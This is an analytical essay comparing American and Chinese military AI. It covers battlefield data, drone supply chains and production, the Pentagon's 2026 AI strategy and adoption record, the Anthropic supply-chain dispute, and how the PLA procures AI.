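The United States collects data on China in the same way, and has done so with other rivals for longer. The US Navy has recorded foreign submarines since the early Cold War, so it probably has the better library of submarine sounds, though both countries keep theirs secret.

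### Two decades of American war

In its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) says one of America's main advantages is its operational data from two decades of fighting and intelligence work that "no other military can replicate". China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, long before drones and digital sensors could record a war.

Much of the American data is relevant in a way that factory data is not, but a large part comes from Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria, where American aircraft mostly flew unchallenged and the targets were often pickup trucks and men on foot. That video gives a model few examples of warships and very few of jamming. For a war over Taiwan, a month of radar recordings from the Taiwan Strait may be more useful than years of video from Afghanistan, and the PLA can make such recordings every day. However, peacetime recordings are incomplete, because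 armed forces keep some radar settings and tactics hidden until a war begins.

The Pentagon also has trouble getting access to usable data. It concedes in its own strategy that the data advantage is "meaningless" if developers and operators cannot exploit it. An older article in War on the Rocks estimated that a typical defence analyst spent up to 80% of the working day finding data, getting permission to use it and cleaning it. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, preferred to compare military data to mineral ore, according to another War on the Rocks article. The Pentagon does not own some military data. Technology experts told a Senate hearing that restrictions on owning the data its jets and submarines collect undermine the American advantage, Delaney reports in *For US to keep military edge over China and Russia*.

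Experience of using data in war may remain useful after the data itself no longer is. In 2007 the NSA began combining intercepted signals, satellite images and reports from raids in Iraq to help troops avoid roadside bombs. Goldman and Grossman write that processing the information inside Iraq cut the time it took to reach soldiers from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. Recordings of Iraqi insurgents will not help anyone find a Chinese destroyer, but people who have built such a system during a war know which parts fail, something the PLA has had to learn from exercises.

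### Lessons from Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine produces the kind of data that the United States and China lack, from a battlefield where each side jams and shoots down the other's drones. Kempkey and colleagues report that Ukraine's Avengers system, which searches drone video, was marking about 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024. When a drone films a strike, the video also shows whether the system was right, much as a factory robot's data shows whether it dropped the part.

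Jamming led to one of the best-documented uses of AI in the war. A Ukrainian pilot flies a drone towards a target by radio and marks the target on the screen before the drone comes within range of Russian jammers. Software then finds the same patch of the image in each new video frame and steers towards it without a radio link. Goldman and Grossman note that expensive weapons have been able to do this since the 1970s. The technology has since become cheaper, and the American start-up Auterion is working with a Ukrainian drone maker, Vyriy, to produce such drones in large numbers. American engineers therefore learn some of their lessons directly from a company supplying the front.

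China learns about combat mostly through Russia. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons and develop systems together. Russia can also learn from its own autonomous targeting, since its Lancet drones carry small Nvidia computers that recognize targets in the last part of the flight. Chinese suppliers can learn from Russian customers which components fail in the cold or under jamming. But Russia may exchange lessons without handing over the original labelled video, which a developer needs to train a model. Even with that video, neither country would learn much about finding ships across hundreds of kilometres of ocean.

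The 2026 conflict with Iran gave the United States more direct experience than China, which was not fighting. American forces could record incoming missiles and drones with their own sensors and label each recording by whether the defence worked. China depends on what its satellites and ships observed and what Iran is willing to share. In public, PLA writers have emphasised that cheap drones can use up expensive missiles, a lesson more about cost than AI.

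In February, Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln near the Strait of Hormuz, but Washington said the weapons had not come close, The Star reports. If Washington is right, Iran has no recording of a successful attack to pass on to PLA planners who want to strike carriers.

Data from any of these wars also goes out of date. Once soldiers learn what a targeting model looks for, they change their camouflage and decoys, and the model needs new examples.

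### How far simulation can replace experience

Both countries are trying to make up for missing data with simulation. The Pentagon describes its simulation project, Ender's Foundry, as a way to stay ahead of enemies that use AI. In one request, the PLA sought a system to coordinate autonomous vehicles with reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error. The trials usually take place in simulation, where losing even large numbers of drones costs almost nothing.

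Simulation works best where the physics is well understood, such as how a drone responds to wind or how radar waves bounce off a hull of known shape. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted them for this kind of work. Large simulations need a lot of compute, which favours the United States, but narrow ones can run on a few chips.

The accuracy of a simulated radar image of an American destroyer depends on the information used to make it. Chinese engineers may know the hull's shape from photographs, but they have to guess at its coatings and at how the crew will disguise it. They need some real radar images of the ship to check those guesses. Synthetic data can therefore make a small set of real images much more useful, but it cannot entirely replace them.

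An enemy commander is much harder to simulate than a hull because no law of physics determines whether a commander will defend a port or abandon it. The designers have to write in their own assumptions. If they assume the enemy always defends the port, the software will become very good at beating an enemy that does so.

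## Industrial capacity and the mass production of drones

An army that wants to field thousands of AI-equipped drones needs a source of hardware as well as software. Each drone needs motors, a battery and a camera, and much of the world's supply of those parts originates in China. China leads in small drones, and American companies are trying to catch up.

### Inside a small drone

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a quadcopter that a pilot steers into its target while watching its camera feed through goggles. Each of its four motors turns a propeller by running current through copper coils beside permanent magnets. A circuit board called the flight controller calculates how fast each motor should turn from the pilot's radio commands and the drone's motion sensor readings. A second board, the speed controller, supplies the motors with the current they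 need. The other parts are a frame, a lithium battery, a camera, radios and an explosive.

China holds about 80% of the world market for such drones and their parts, according to Tollast's *Drones* (2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London. Figures for individual parts are less complete. In the table below, the Chinese shares come from *The Drone Supply Chain War*, an article by the Washington think tank CSIS, and the counts of American companies come from War on the Rocks' *Mapping America's Domestic Drone Supply Chain* (2026).

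| Part | China's share of supply | American makers |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | about 90% of the world's sintered magnets | 16 |
| Batteries | about two-thirds of lithium processing and over 70% of graphite anode material | about 10 |
| Flight controllers and their software | no sound figure | 17 |
| Cameras | no sound figure, but China dominates the germanium used in thermal lenses | 16 |

The number of companies does not indicate how much they produce, and many of them certify their own compliance with the American rules against Chinese parts.

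There is no figure for flight controllers because even manufacturers often don't know where their chips come from. In a 2024 American survey that Tollast cites, 44% of 200 companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries. These chips are older, cheaper designs, not the advanced ones that Washington tries to keep from China. A plant that makes them costs about 20% more to run in Taiwan than in China. In 2025 a Ukrainian shop sold a Chinese flight controller and speed controller together for $70, while a pair that met American rules cost about $180.

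Magnets may be a smaller problem than they appear because each drone needs so little magnet material. By CSIS's figures, each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of magnet, so a quadcopter needs 20 to 60 grams and a million quadcopters need 20 to 60 tonnes. Tollast expected European factories to make about 2,000 tonnes of magnets in 2025, mostly for carmakers. Magnets from outside China can cost ten times as much, but a few dozen grams would probably still add little to the price of a drone that costs thousands of dollars. A small stockpile would cover a great many drones, and CSIS recommends modest reserves, just large enough to buy time if China restricts exports. However, a magnet from a European factory may still contain metal refined in China, which refines about 91% of the world's rare earths, according to S&P Global.

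Batteries are harder to replace. Analysts cited by CEPA, another Washington think tank, think the United States would need at least five years to build enough capacity to meet military demand for one common type, lithium iron phosphate. Consistent quality is another obstacle. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that anyone can build a motor, but few can build "10,000 motors that are all the same" at a competitive price. Chinese manufacturers have spent thirty years learning to do that.

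### What Chinese export controls have done

China began restricting drone exports in 2023 and has tightened the rules several times. Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a Ukrainian study based partly on a survey of 30 manufacturers, describes these restrictions. In June 2023 China banned exports of larger long-range drones to Russia and Ukraine. In September it began requiring licences for engines, infrared cameras and some radios. A year later it restricted motors, flight controllers, frames and ordinary cameras as well.

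Twelve of the 30 manufacturers reported delays in deliveries from China, and some parts tripled in price. Ukrainian companies bought through intermediaries in countries such as Poland and Vietnam, found other suppliers or made parts themselves. China's share of Ukraine's imports of drone parts, by value, fell from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to about 38% in the first half of 2025. The real fall was probably smaller, since customs records may list a Chinese part under the country it last passed through. Twenty-nine of the 30 manufacturers still bought something from China.

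China's export controls made drones more expensive and slower to build, but Ukrainian output kept growing throughout. However, China did not try very hard to stop production, and it applied the same controls less strictly to Russia. Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the Ukrainian company TAF Drones, was negotiating to buy the entire output of a Chinese factory that made about 100,000 motors a month when Russian buyers bought the factory.

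According to CEPA, Beijing stopped battery exports to Skydio, an American drone maker, in 2024 because of its cooperation with Taiwan, and Skydio had to ration its batteries. In a war with the United States, China could stop battery exports to every American company at once.

American law is meant to prepare for that, but it makes drones scarcer in the meantime. Since 2020 it has barred the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios or cameras. War on the Rocks reported in June 2026 that the government had recently closed a loophole that let in Chinese motors. The ban will extend to Chinese battery materials on 1 January 2028. According to an opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026), manufacturers need 18 to 24 months to qualify a new component, so a company that had not started by the summer of 2026 will probably miss the deadline.

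### American programmes and Chinese capacity

The Pentagon launched its Replicator programme in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly. In an essay for Foreign Affairs, the American defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) writes that it produced only hundreds. He blames an industry that has spent decades building small numbers of very expensive weapons.

Its successor, Drone Dominance, began in December 2025 with plans to spend $1 billion. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly their drones, and the best performers get the largest orders. After the first Gauntlet, the Pentagon wanted all the drones it ordered within four and a half months. Roblin (2026) found in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that after more than five months the companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 on order.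 Only three of the eleven companies had finished delivering, and the Pentagon had not yet formally accepted the drones from one of those three. Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of parts that comply with American law. The programme's managers expected this shortage and placed large orders partly to give suppliers a reason to expand.

The delivery figures work out to roughly 2,500 drones a month. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon wants 200,000 by 2027. At the current rate, that would take more than six years. Scharre puts the target at 340,000. The first order is a poor basis for a forecast, though, because the companies were still building their production lines.

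The drones also improved quickly. In the first Gauntlet, only 24% flew 10 kilometres. In the second, held in August 2026, all eleven models in the long-distance trials reached 15 kilometres. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* reports that the second round also included night flights and tests against jamming. The Pentagon then planned to buy about 60,000 drones. Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions* values the round at $300 million, or about $5,000 per drone.

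Ukraine's defence minister has said that the country needs 400,000 unmanned systems a month to compete with Russia. The 60,000 American drones would last four and a half days at that rate. Scharre puts Ukrainian production at four million a year, and War on the Rocks cites an estimate that Ukraine aims to build more than seven million one-way attack drones in 2026. Ukraine made only a few thousand drones in 2022, so a country at war can expand production very fast if it can buy the parts.

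China does not publish its output of military drones, so analysts have to infer its capacity from its civilian industry. The single motor factory that Yakovenko lost to Russian buyers made enough motors for 25,000 quadcopters a month, ten times the American delivery rate. China would still have to add explosives and secure radios, and train pilots, but Ukraine did all of that within about two years.

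Building larger unmanned aircraft is a different industry from building quadcopters, because each aircraft needs a jet engine and costs far more. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, Chinese forces displayed several models that could fly autonomously beside piloted fighters. *US, China race to build AI weapons as autonomous arms competition heats up* cites three American defence and intelligence officials who said the Pentagon had concluded that its programme for unmanned combat aircraft was behind China's. In March 2026 the defence company Anduril began building similar aircraft at a factory near Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule.

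The Pentagon's conclusion is worth taking seriously because it went against American pride and led officials to press companies to speed up. But the evidence for it is secret, and officials who want a larger budget have a reason to share such findings with reporters. An aircraft in a parade may be years from service or only a mock-up, and the Ohio factory's early start does not show how many aircraft it can build. Frenkel and colleagues also report that it is unclear which country is furthest ahead.

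### When numbers beat quality

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better a smaller force must be to match a larger one, and found that the answer depends on how the two sides fight.

Suppose Red has R units and Blue has B. Each Red unit destroys r Blue units an hour, and each Blue unit destroys b Red units. Blue then loses r × R units an hour and Red loses b × B. The fight is even if both sides lose the same fraction of their force each hour:

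rR ÷ B = bB ÷ R, or rR² = bB²

Under the square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. If Red outnumbers Blue three to one, Blue's units must be nine times as effective to match it, because Blue faces three times as much fire and has three times as many targets to destroy.

The square law fits a fight in which every unit can see and reach every enemy, and picks a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last one. Tanks on open ground come close to this. In a narrow street, where units meet one at a time, the larger force cannot use its extra units. It also gains less when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force in the same area gives the enemy more to hit. In both cases Lanchester's linear law applies, and strength is effectiveness multiplied by number. Blue's units then need to be only three times as effective.

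If 900 Red units fight 300 Blue units of equal quality, Red destroys all of Blue's units under either law. About 850 Red units survive under the square law and 600 under the linear law.

The square law fits expendable drones poorly. A tank that destroys its target can fire again, but a one-way drone, like ammunition, is used up in its first attack. The benefit of numbers is therefore proportional. If ten drones destroy one vehicle on average, thirty destroy three. Quality can matter as much as quantity. If only a quarter of a side's drones reach the target area, getting all of them there is worth as much as quadrupling production.

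How much a larger drone force helps depends on the defences it faces. Suppose a base can shoot down 80 drones before it runs out of interceptors. A raid of 100 gets 20 through and a raid of 300 gets 220 through, so tripling the raid gets eleven times as many drones through. If the base can instead stop 80% of any raid, the larger one gets only 60 through. If every drone uses the same radio link and the defender jams it, 300 drones may do no better than 100.

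### The evidence from Ukraine and Iran

Cheap drones clearly kill on a large scale. By late 2024, Russian and Ukrainian officials both attributed more than 70% of losses of people and equipment to drones. Both governments have reasons to promote their drone programmes, though, and both armies were short of artillery shells, which would have raised the drones' share.

Armies also lose large numbers of drones to jamming, accidents, bad weather and pilots' mistakes, which Tollast writes that observers often overlook. Destroying a tank has typically taken more than ten FPV drones, and in July 2025 one Russian tank with heavy added armour reportedly took 60. At $500 each, those 60 drones would cost $30,000, much less than a single long-range Spike missile at $250,000. At the $5,000 each that the Pentagon expects to pay, they would cost $300,000, and the missile might be the better buy. The two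 drone prices are not strictly comparable, since quoted Ukrainian prices often leave out labour, control equipment and the explosive. Still, mass production is much less of an advantage to an army when each drone costs several times as much.

Cheap weapons have had some of their greatest successes at sea. By Scharre's count, Ukrainian drone boats and anti-ship missiles sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and damaged dozens more in the first two years of the war. A drone boat costs about $300,000 and can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions.

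Russia and Ukraine both have enormous numbers of drones, but these have not given either side a quick victory on land. Constant observation from the air makes it hard for either to gather troops for an attack. If that pattern held elsewhere, a country could lose badly without large numbers of drones but might gain little more than a stalemate by building them.

The 2026 war with Iran tested a weaker country's drones and missiles against the best American defences. Scharre writes that the United States, Israel and the Gulf states shot down 1,700 Iranian drones and ballistic missiles. The interception rate cannot be calculated from this figure without the number launched. Scharre thinks the defenders cannot keep paying what these interceptions cost.

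The cost of intercepting a drone depends heavily on the interceptor. The table shows the cost of each interceptor Scharre lists as a multiple of the cost of an Iranian Shahed drone, using both of his figures for the Shahed.

| Interceptor | Cost | Against a $35,000 drone | Against a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 times the drone's cost | 571 times |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 times | 18 times |
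| Merops | $15,000 | 0.4 times | 2 times |

The American company Perennial Autonomy, which also won the long-range part of the second Gauntlet, developed the Merops interceptor for Ukraine. With enough of them, the defender could spend less than the attacker, at least if the higher estimate of the Shahed's cost is right. Even a Patriot can be worth firing if it saves something valuable. The E-3 radar aircraft that Iran destroyed cost $300 million, and the United States has only 15 left.

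Interceptor stocks are a more urgent problem than cost. In Scharre's account, the United States used roughly half its Patriot missiles and 50 to 80% of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles, in the first months of the war. Defense Daily reports that the Congressional Budget Office later estimated that half to two-thirds of the missile interceptors the United States had in June 2025 were gone. Replacing them will take years. The same stocks protect American bases in Asia, so using them against Iran's cheap weapons has left the United States temporarily weaker against China.

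This only partly supports the case for cheap drones because, by Scharre's own account, missiles rather than drones destroyed the E-3 and hit five refuelling aircraft. Iran's drones helped to distract the defenders and use up their interceptors, but a country with only drones might have done much less damage.

### Scharre's argument and the Pacific

Scharre concludes from these wars that the United States has no discernible advantage in drones or AI and will not be able to gain a lasting one. For decades it relied on better technology, first nuclear weapons and then stealth aircraft and precision missiles, to offset larger enemy forces. But any country can build cheap drones, and Chinese AI models are only a few months behind American ones, partly because of distillation. Any advantage therefore depends on which armed forces learn to use the technology first.

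Production figures support Scharre's claim of "parity" on drones, and even suggest that the United States is behind, but the claim goes too far on AI. He relies on Epoch AI's estimate from October 2025 that open-weight models trailed by three months, but later US government tests put leading Chinese models six to eight months behind in the first half of 2026. Scharre also wants Washington to keep advanced chips from China, because running AI across a whole military takes a lot of computing power. He compares computing power today to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. By that measure the United States still has a large advantage, although data centres cannot make up for a shortage of batteries.

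Distance limits how far the lessons of Ukraine and Iran apply to a war between the United States and China. The drones in the second Gauntlet flew 15 kilometres. Guam, the nearest large American base on American soil, is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan, and even the strait between Taiwan and the Chinese mainland is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Neither country's quadcopters can cover these distances on their own. They would be useful to troops fighting on land, or if a ship or aircraft carried them close to the enemy.

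Ukraine's long-range drones can fly up to 600 miles (about 970 kilometres). That is far enough to fly from mainland China well past the Taiwan Strait, but not far enough to reach the strait from Guam. Mass-produced drones with this range would favour China unless American forces could launch them from ships or from allied territory such as Japan. A drone that could cross the Pacific would need more fuel and a bigger engine, so it would not be cheap.

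The United States would also have to transport its drones to the war zone. In a war of a few weeks, each side would fight mostly with the drones and missiles it already had nearby. In a war of many months, both sides would use up their stocks, and China would have a much larger advantage because it could replace its losses from factories just behind the front.

Allies could close part of the industrial gap. Taiwan makes precision camera mounts and older chips, Japan can supply magnets, and Sony makes camera sensors. Ukrainian designs have already entered the American programme. TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO won a Department of War competition* reports that the British company Skycutter won the first Gauntlet with a drone developed by Ukraine's SkyFall. But Tollast found that Taiwan expected to build only about 10,000 tactical drones in 2025, and that Ukraine was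 unlikely to have drones to spare soon. Asian suppliers would also be close to the fighting in a Pacific war.

### How much AI the drones carry

Most of these drones contain very little AI. Scharre writes that people pilot most of them remotely, and that their automation is mainly simple, such as following a set route or flying home after losing contact. In late 2025, Tollast found that only a small percentage of the tactical drones in Ukraine could lock on to a target by themselves.

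The better American models now include that feature. One is the Archer AI, made by the California company Neros, which came first in the close-combat part of the second Gauntlet. The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026). The software helps against jamming, but its task is narrow, so a lead in frontier models does little to improve it. Both armies in Ukraine also avoid jamming without relying on AI, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot block.

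Greater autonomy could make large numbers of drones much more valuable. An FPV drone needs a trained pilot for its whole flight, so an army with a million drones and a thousand pilots can fly only a thousand at a time. If one operator could direct a hundred drones that divided the targets among themselves, the army could use far more of its stock at once and could overwhelm defences that would stop drones arriving a few at a time. Two US officials told Frenkel and colleagues that China is developing systems for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input. Neither the United States nor China has shown in combat that such a swarm works against a capable enemy.

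## How fast each military puts AI into service

After a drone swarm, chatbot or targeting program works in a trial, it still has to reach trained units, and their commanders have to trust it enough to use it. The Pentagon has published a good deal about how quickly this happens in its own forces. The best public evidence on the PLA is a large collection of purchase notices, which cover the process only up to the contract award.

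Six steps can delay either military in getting a commercial AI model into use by trained units. Engineers need data, security officials have to approve the software, testers have to find out how often it fails, and contracting officers have to agree on terms with the supplier. Soldiers then have to learn the system, and the armed forces have to change their doctrine, or official methods of fighting, to get much out of it.

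### How ChatGPT reached the Pentagon

OpenAI won its first Pentagon contract, worth $200 million, in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. When the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil that December with Google's Gemini, officials said OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. Both arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The military version of ChatGPT is for sensitive but unclassified work, mostly documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

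Security approval is the more likely cause of the delay, since OpenAI already had a contract. Before software can run on a military network, an official has to sign an "authority to operate", which accepts the security risk on the department's behalf. This can take up to 18 months, according to remarks by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, in Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley*. He said that simpler contracts and short video pitches, by contrast, had cut the time for choosing a supplier from months to less than ten days.

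The nine-month wait was longer than the American lead in models in early 2026. By the time Pentagon staff could open ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, anyone in the PLA could have downloaded GLM-5.2, which was about as good as the model OpenAI was selling when officials first promised ChatGPT. American staff did have Gemini, a frontier model, throughout. The next OpenAI model should arrive faster because OpenAI's software is now connected and approved.

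### The strategy of 9 January 2026

In the Department of War's AI strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set out to shorten such delays. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and attached deadlines to most of his orders. The strategy centres on seven Pace-Setting Projects, each with a single leader, monthly reviews and six months to hold a first demonstration with military users.

| Project | Purpose |
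|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help commanders manage a battle, from planning a campaign to choosing strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster and better simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence becomes a weapon in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Deterrence relies on changing pressure instead of fixed deployments |
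| GenAI.mil | All three million staff get commercial AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take on office work |

Every military service, regional command and defence agency also had to pick at least three projects of its own to follow soon after these seven.

Hegseth's other orders address specific obstacles. The Pentagon should be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and it will favour suppliers who make that possible. An office that refuses the AI chief's request for data has seven days to justify its refusal. Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services had to permit "any lawful use", so that suppliers could not forbid anything the law allows. Emil Michael, the technology chief, was to set up a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not written into law. Exercises that make no serious use of AI will have their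 funding reviewed.

*The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*, an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, argues that these orders address the right weakness, because the Pentagon has usually failed at adopting technology rather than inventing it. But it warns that the strategy depends on enforcement. If offices don't share their data and security officials won't accept one another's approvals, a few units will excel and little will change elsewhere.

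In September 2026, eight months after Hegseth created the Barrier Removal Board, Stanley still said that security approval could take 18 months and that the process was under review. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon has been trying out AI agents to fill in the paperwork. That may help, since much of the work is writing long compliance documents, but an official still has to read them and accept the risk.

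### What the Pentagon has delivered

GenAI.mil has grown fastest. Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that it had 1.7 million users by July 2026, who had built more than 100,000 AI agents, and that more than 2 million people used it in a single week that September. Those weekly users were about two-thirds of the Pentagon's workforce. A weekly count is better evidence of adoption than the totals officials quoted earlier, which may include people who logged in only once.

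Much of the work remains clerical. Pentagon officials have boasted of using the platform to write reports for Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Writing reports faster frees up staff, but it does not help with combat tasks such as finding submarines.

The Maven Smart System is closer to combat. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a way to search drone video. Palantir now supplies software that combines video, satellite pictures, radar and intelligence reports on one screen, where users can pick out targets, compare ways of attacking them and follow the results. Stanley says it has replaced six to ten older systems. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made it an official long-term programme, according to a Reuters report carried by the Greek site Newsbeast.

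More than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is a twentieth of GenAI.mil's weekly users, though most Pentagon staff have no need for a targeting system. In October, nine years after the project began, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands. Until then, only selected units could use it, and only on the secret network, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. About 5,500 Marines were using it by the summer. The Corps advised commands to appoint someone to introduce the system, but it had not yet published its implementation plan when it opened access.

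Maven has also been used in war. Defence officials say American forces used it to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, or about 21 an hour. No PLA system has a comparable record. The American figure measures speed, but judging accuracy at that pace would also require the number of targets that the system or its users got wrong.

The Pentagon's more ambitious battlefield projects are at an earlier stage. It announced Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before the six-month deadline. The system's AI agents are meant to scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options within seconds, with people making the targeting decisions. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes testing and operational evaluation as still to come. Three regional commands, including the one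 responsible for the Pacific, are partners in the project, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

Swarm Forge held a week of trials in Florida in late June. According to Jamison (2026) in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, it drew 133 applications and chose 25 companies, some of which only observed. All 25 got contracts to continue experimenting, so they moved quickly from application to paid work, but these experiments are still far from giving a battalion a swarm it can fly.

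On 30 September, Hegseth announced a separate Autonomous Warfare Command, evidently because he thought the services were taking up drones too slowly. Its leaders want it to reach a first working capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters with some of the powers of an armed service. Horowitz's theory would predict resistance from services built around piloted aircraft and crewed ships, and a new command is one way to bypass them. It is also slow, because Congress has to approve a command of this kind and the services have to give up people and money.

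### Keeping people who understand AI

Hegseth assumes in his memo that good technical staff will want to join a faster-moving department. The memo permits special pay and faster hiring, and gave each part of the department 60 days to produce a plan for AI talent. But the Pentagon is competing with some of the highest-paying employers in the world and cannot match their salaries. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, reports that it has turned to patriotism to attract recruits.

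The Army finds it especially hard to keep officers with these skills. An officer who learns to adapt a model to military data becomes valuable to the companies that sell such models. The Army also favours officers who command units, so time spent writing software can hold back a promotion. Most officers change posts every two or three years, so that work can end just as it becomes useful. In response, the Army announced a separate career field for AI officers in December 2025, which gives them a recognised path to promotion but does little about pay.

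Robotics is further behind. The November memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command gave its planners until 4 December 2026 to tell the services how to set up career fields for robotics. By then the Pentagon had ordered tens of thousands of drones. It can train a drone pilot in weeks, but a unit also needs people who can repair the drones, update their software and work out why they have started to miss their targets. A new career field takes years to produce experienced sergeants.

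### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model on the military's classified networks, but the company would not accept the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses". It asked to exclude mass surveillance of Americans, which it considers a violation of fundamental rights, and fully autonomous weapons, because it does not think current frontier models are reliable enough for them. A Pentagon official told CNN that the military could not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command", as Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business*.

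On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

The courts have since reversed only part of this. On 27 August a federal judge in California permanently blocked Hegseth's broad ban on contractors and one of two risk designations, finding that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which rests on a different law. Harris and Cho describe both rulings in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. A defence contractor may therefore use Claude for its civilian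 customers but not in its work for the Pentagon.

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic could manipulate its software, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that the company could interfere with the government version of Claude after delivery. The judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates, and they also cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks. Any company that trains and updates its own model poses the same risk of manipulation, so the ruling also strengthens the Pentagon's position against its other AI suppliers. Anthropic has challenged the decision.

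Removing Claude turned out to be hard. Maven relied on prompts and procedures that its developers had built with Claude, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*. Staff kept using the model for intelligence and operations against Iran during the dispute, and the removal ran past its deadline at the end of August, according to a BBC report cited in El Colombiano's *El Pentágono dejó de utilizar las herramientas de Anthropic como Claude*. After the September ruling, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). Michael was less categorical when asked on television in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, answering "not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain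 Risk* (2026).

Hegseth's strategy calls for systems whose parts the Pentagon can swap as quickly as commercial companies do. Replacing one model in Maven took at least six months, which suggests that Maven did not meet that standard. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay had warned that rapid model updates could make the Pentagon more dependent on a few suppliers, and Claude's role in Maven is an example of that dependence.

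The Pentagon could have kept Claude for the many tasks that both sides accepted, though it has a fair argument that a commander should not discover mid-war that a supplier forbids the next task. Instead it spent months removing a model that its analysts were using in a war, and lost access to one of the strongest American developers. Eight other companies had agreed by May to supply its classified networks, so it still has several good models. Contract terms were the only obstacle to keeping Claude, and the Pentagon lost time and choice more than basic capability.

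### How a Chinese model reaches the PLA

The PLA describes its modernization in three overlapping phases. Mechanization gave it modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. "Informatization" linked them through networks and sensors. "Intelligentization" adds AI, which is supposed to make sense of the data and speed up decisions. According to Probasco and colleagues, PLA planners want to paralyse an enemy by striking the sensors, communications and headquarters that hold its forces together, and they want AI to find the weak points.

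China's policy of military-civil fusion is supposed to supply the technology. Chinese leaders have tried since 1978 to bring the civilian and defence economies closer together. Under Deng Xiaoping, this meant having arms factories make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence plans. The policy opens military contracts to civilian companies and universities, partly to get their technology and partly to make the state-owned arms companies compete.

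A PLA unit can get a commercial model quickly. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 also wanted a DeepSeek model that had been public for about four months. Many PLA requests give suppliers three to six months to deliver. On that schedule, the laboratory's researchers would have had a working system seven to ten months after the model's release. That is close to the nine months ChatGPT took to reach GenAI.mil, but the laboratory was buying for a small group of researchers, while the Pentagon was preparing a service for three million people.

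Open-weight models also spare the PLA some of the trouble that the Pentagon had with Anthropic, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once the PLA has downloaded it, and no Chinese company has to agree to "any lawful use". A PLA unit still has to connect the model to secret data, secure it and test whether it works, and little is public about how long those steps take.

### What the contracts show

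CSET researchers have built two collections of PLA documents covering 2023 and 2024. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract award notices. The 9,000 requests that Probasco and colleagues reviewed were issued before the PLA had chosen a supplier.

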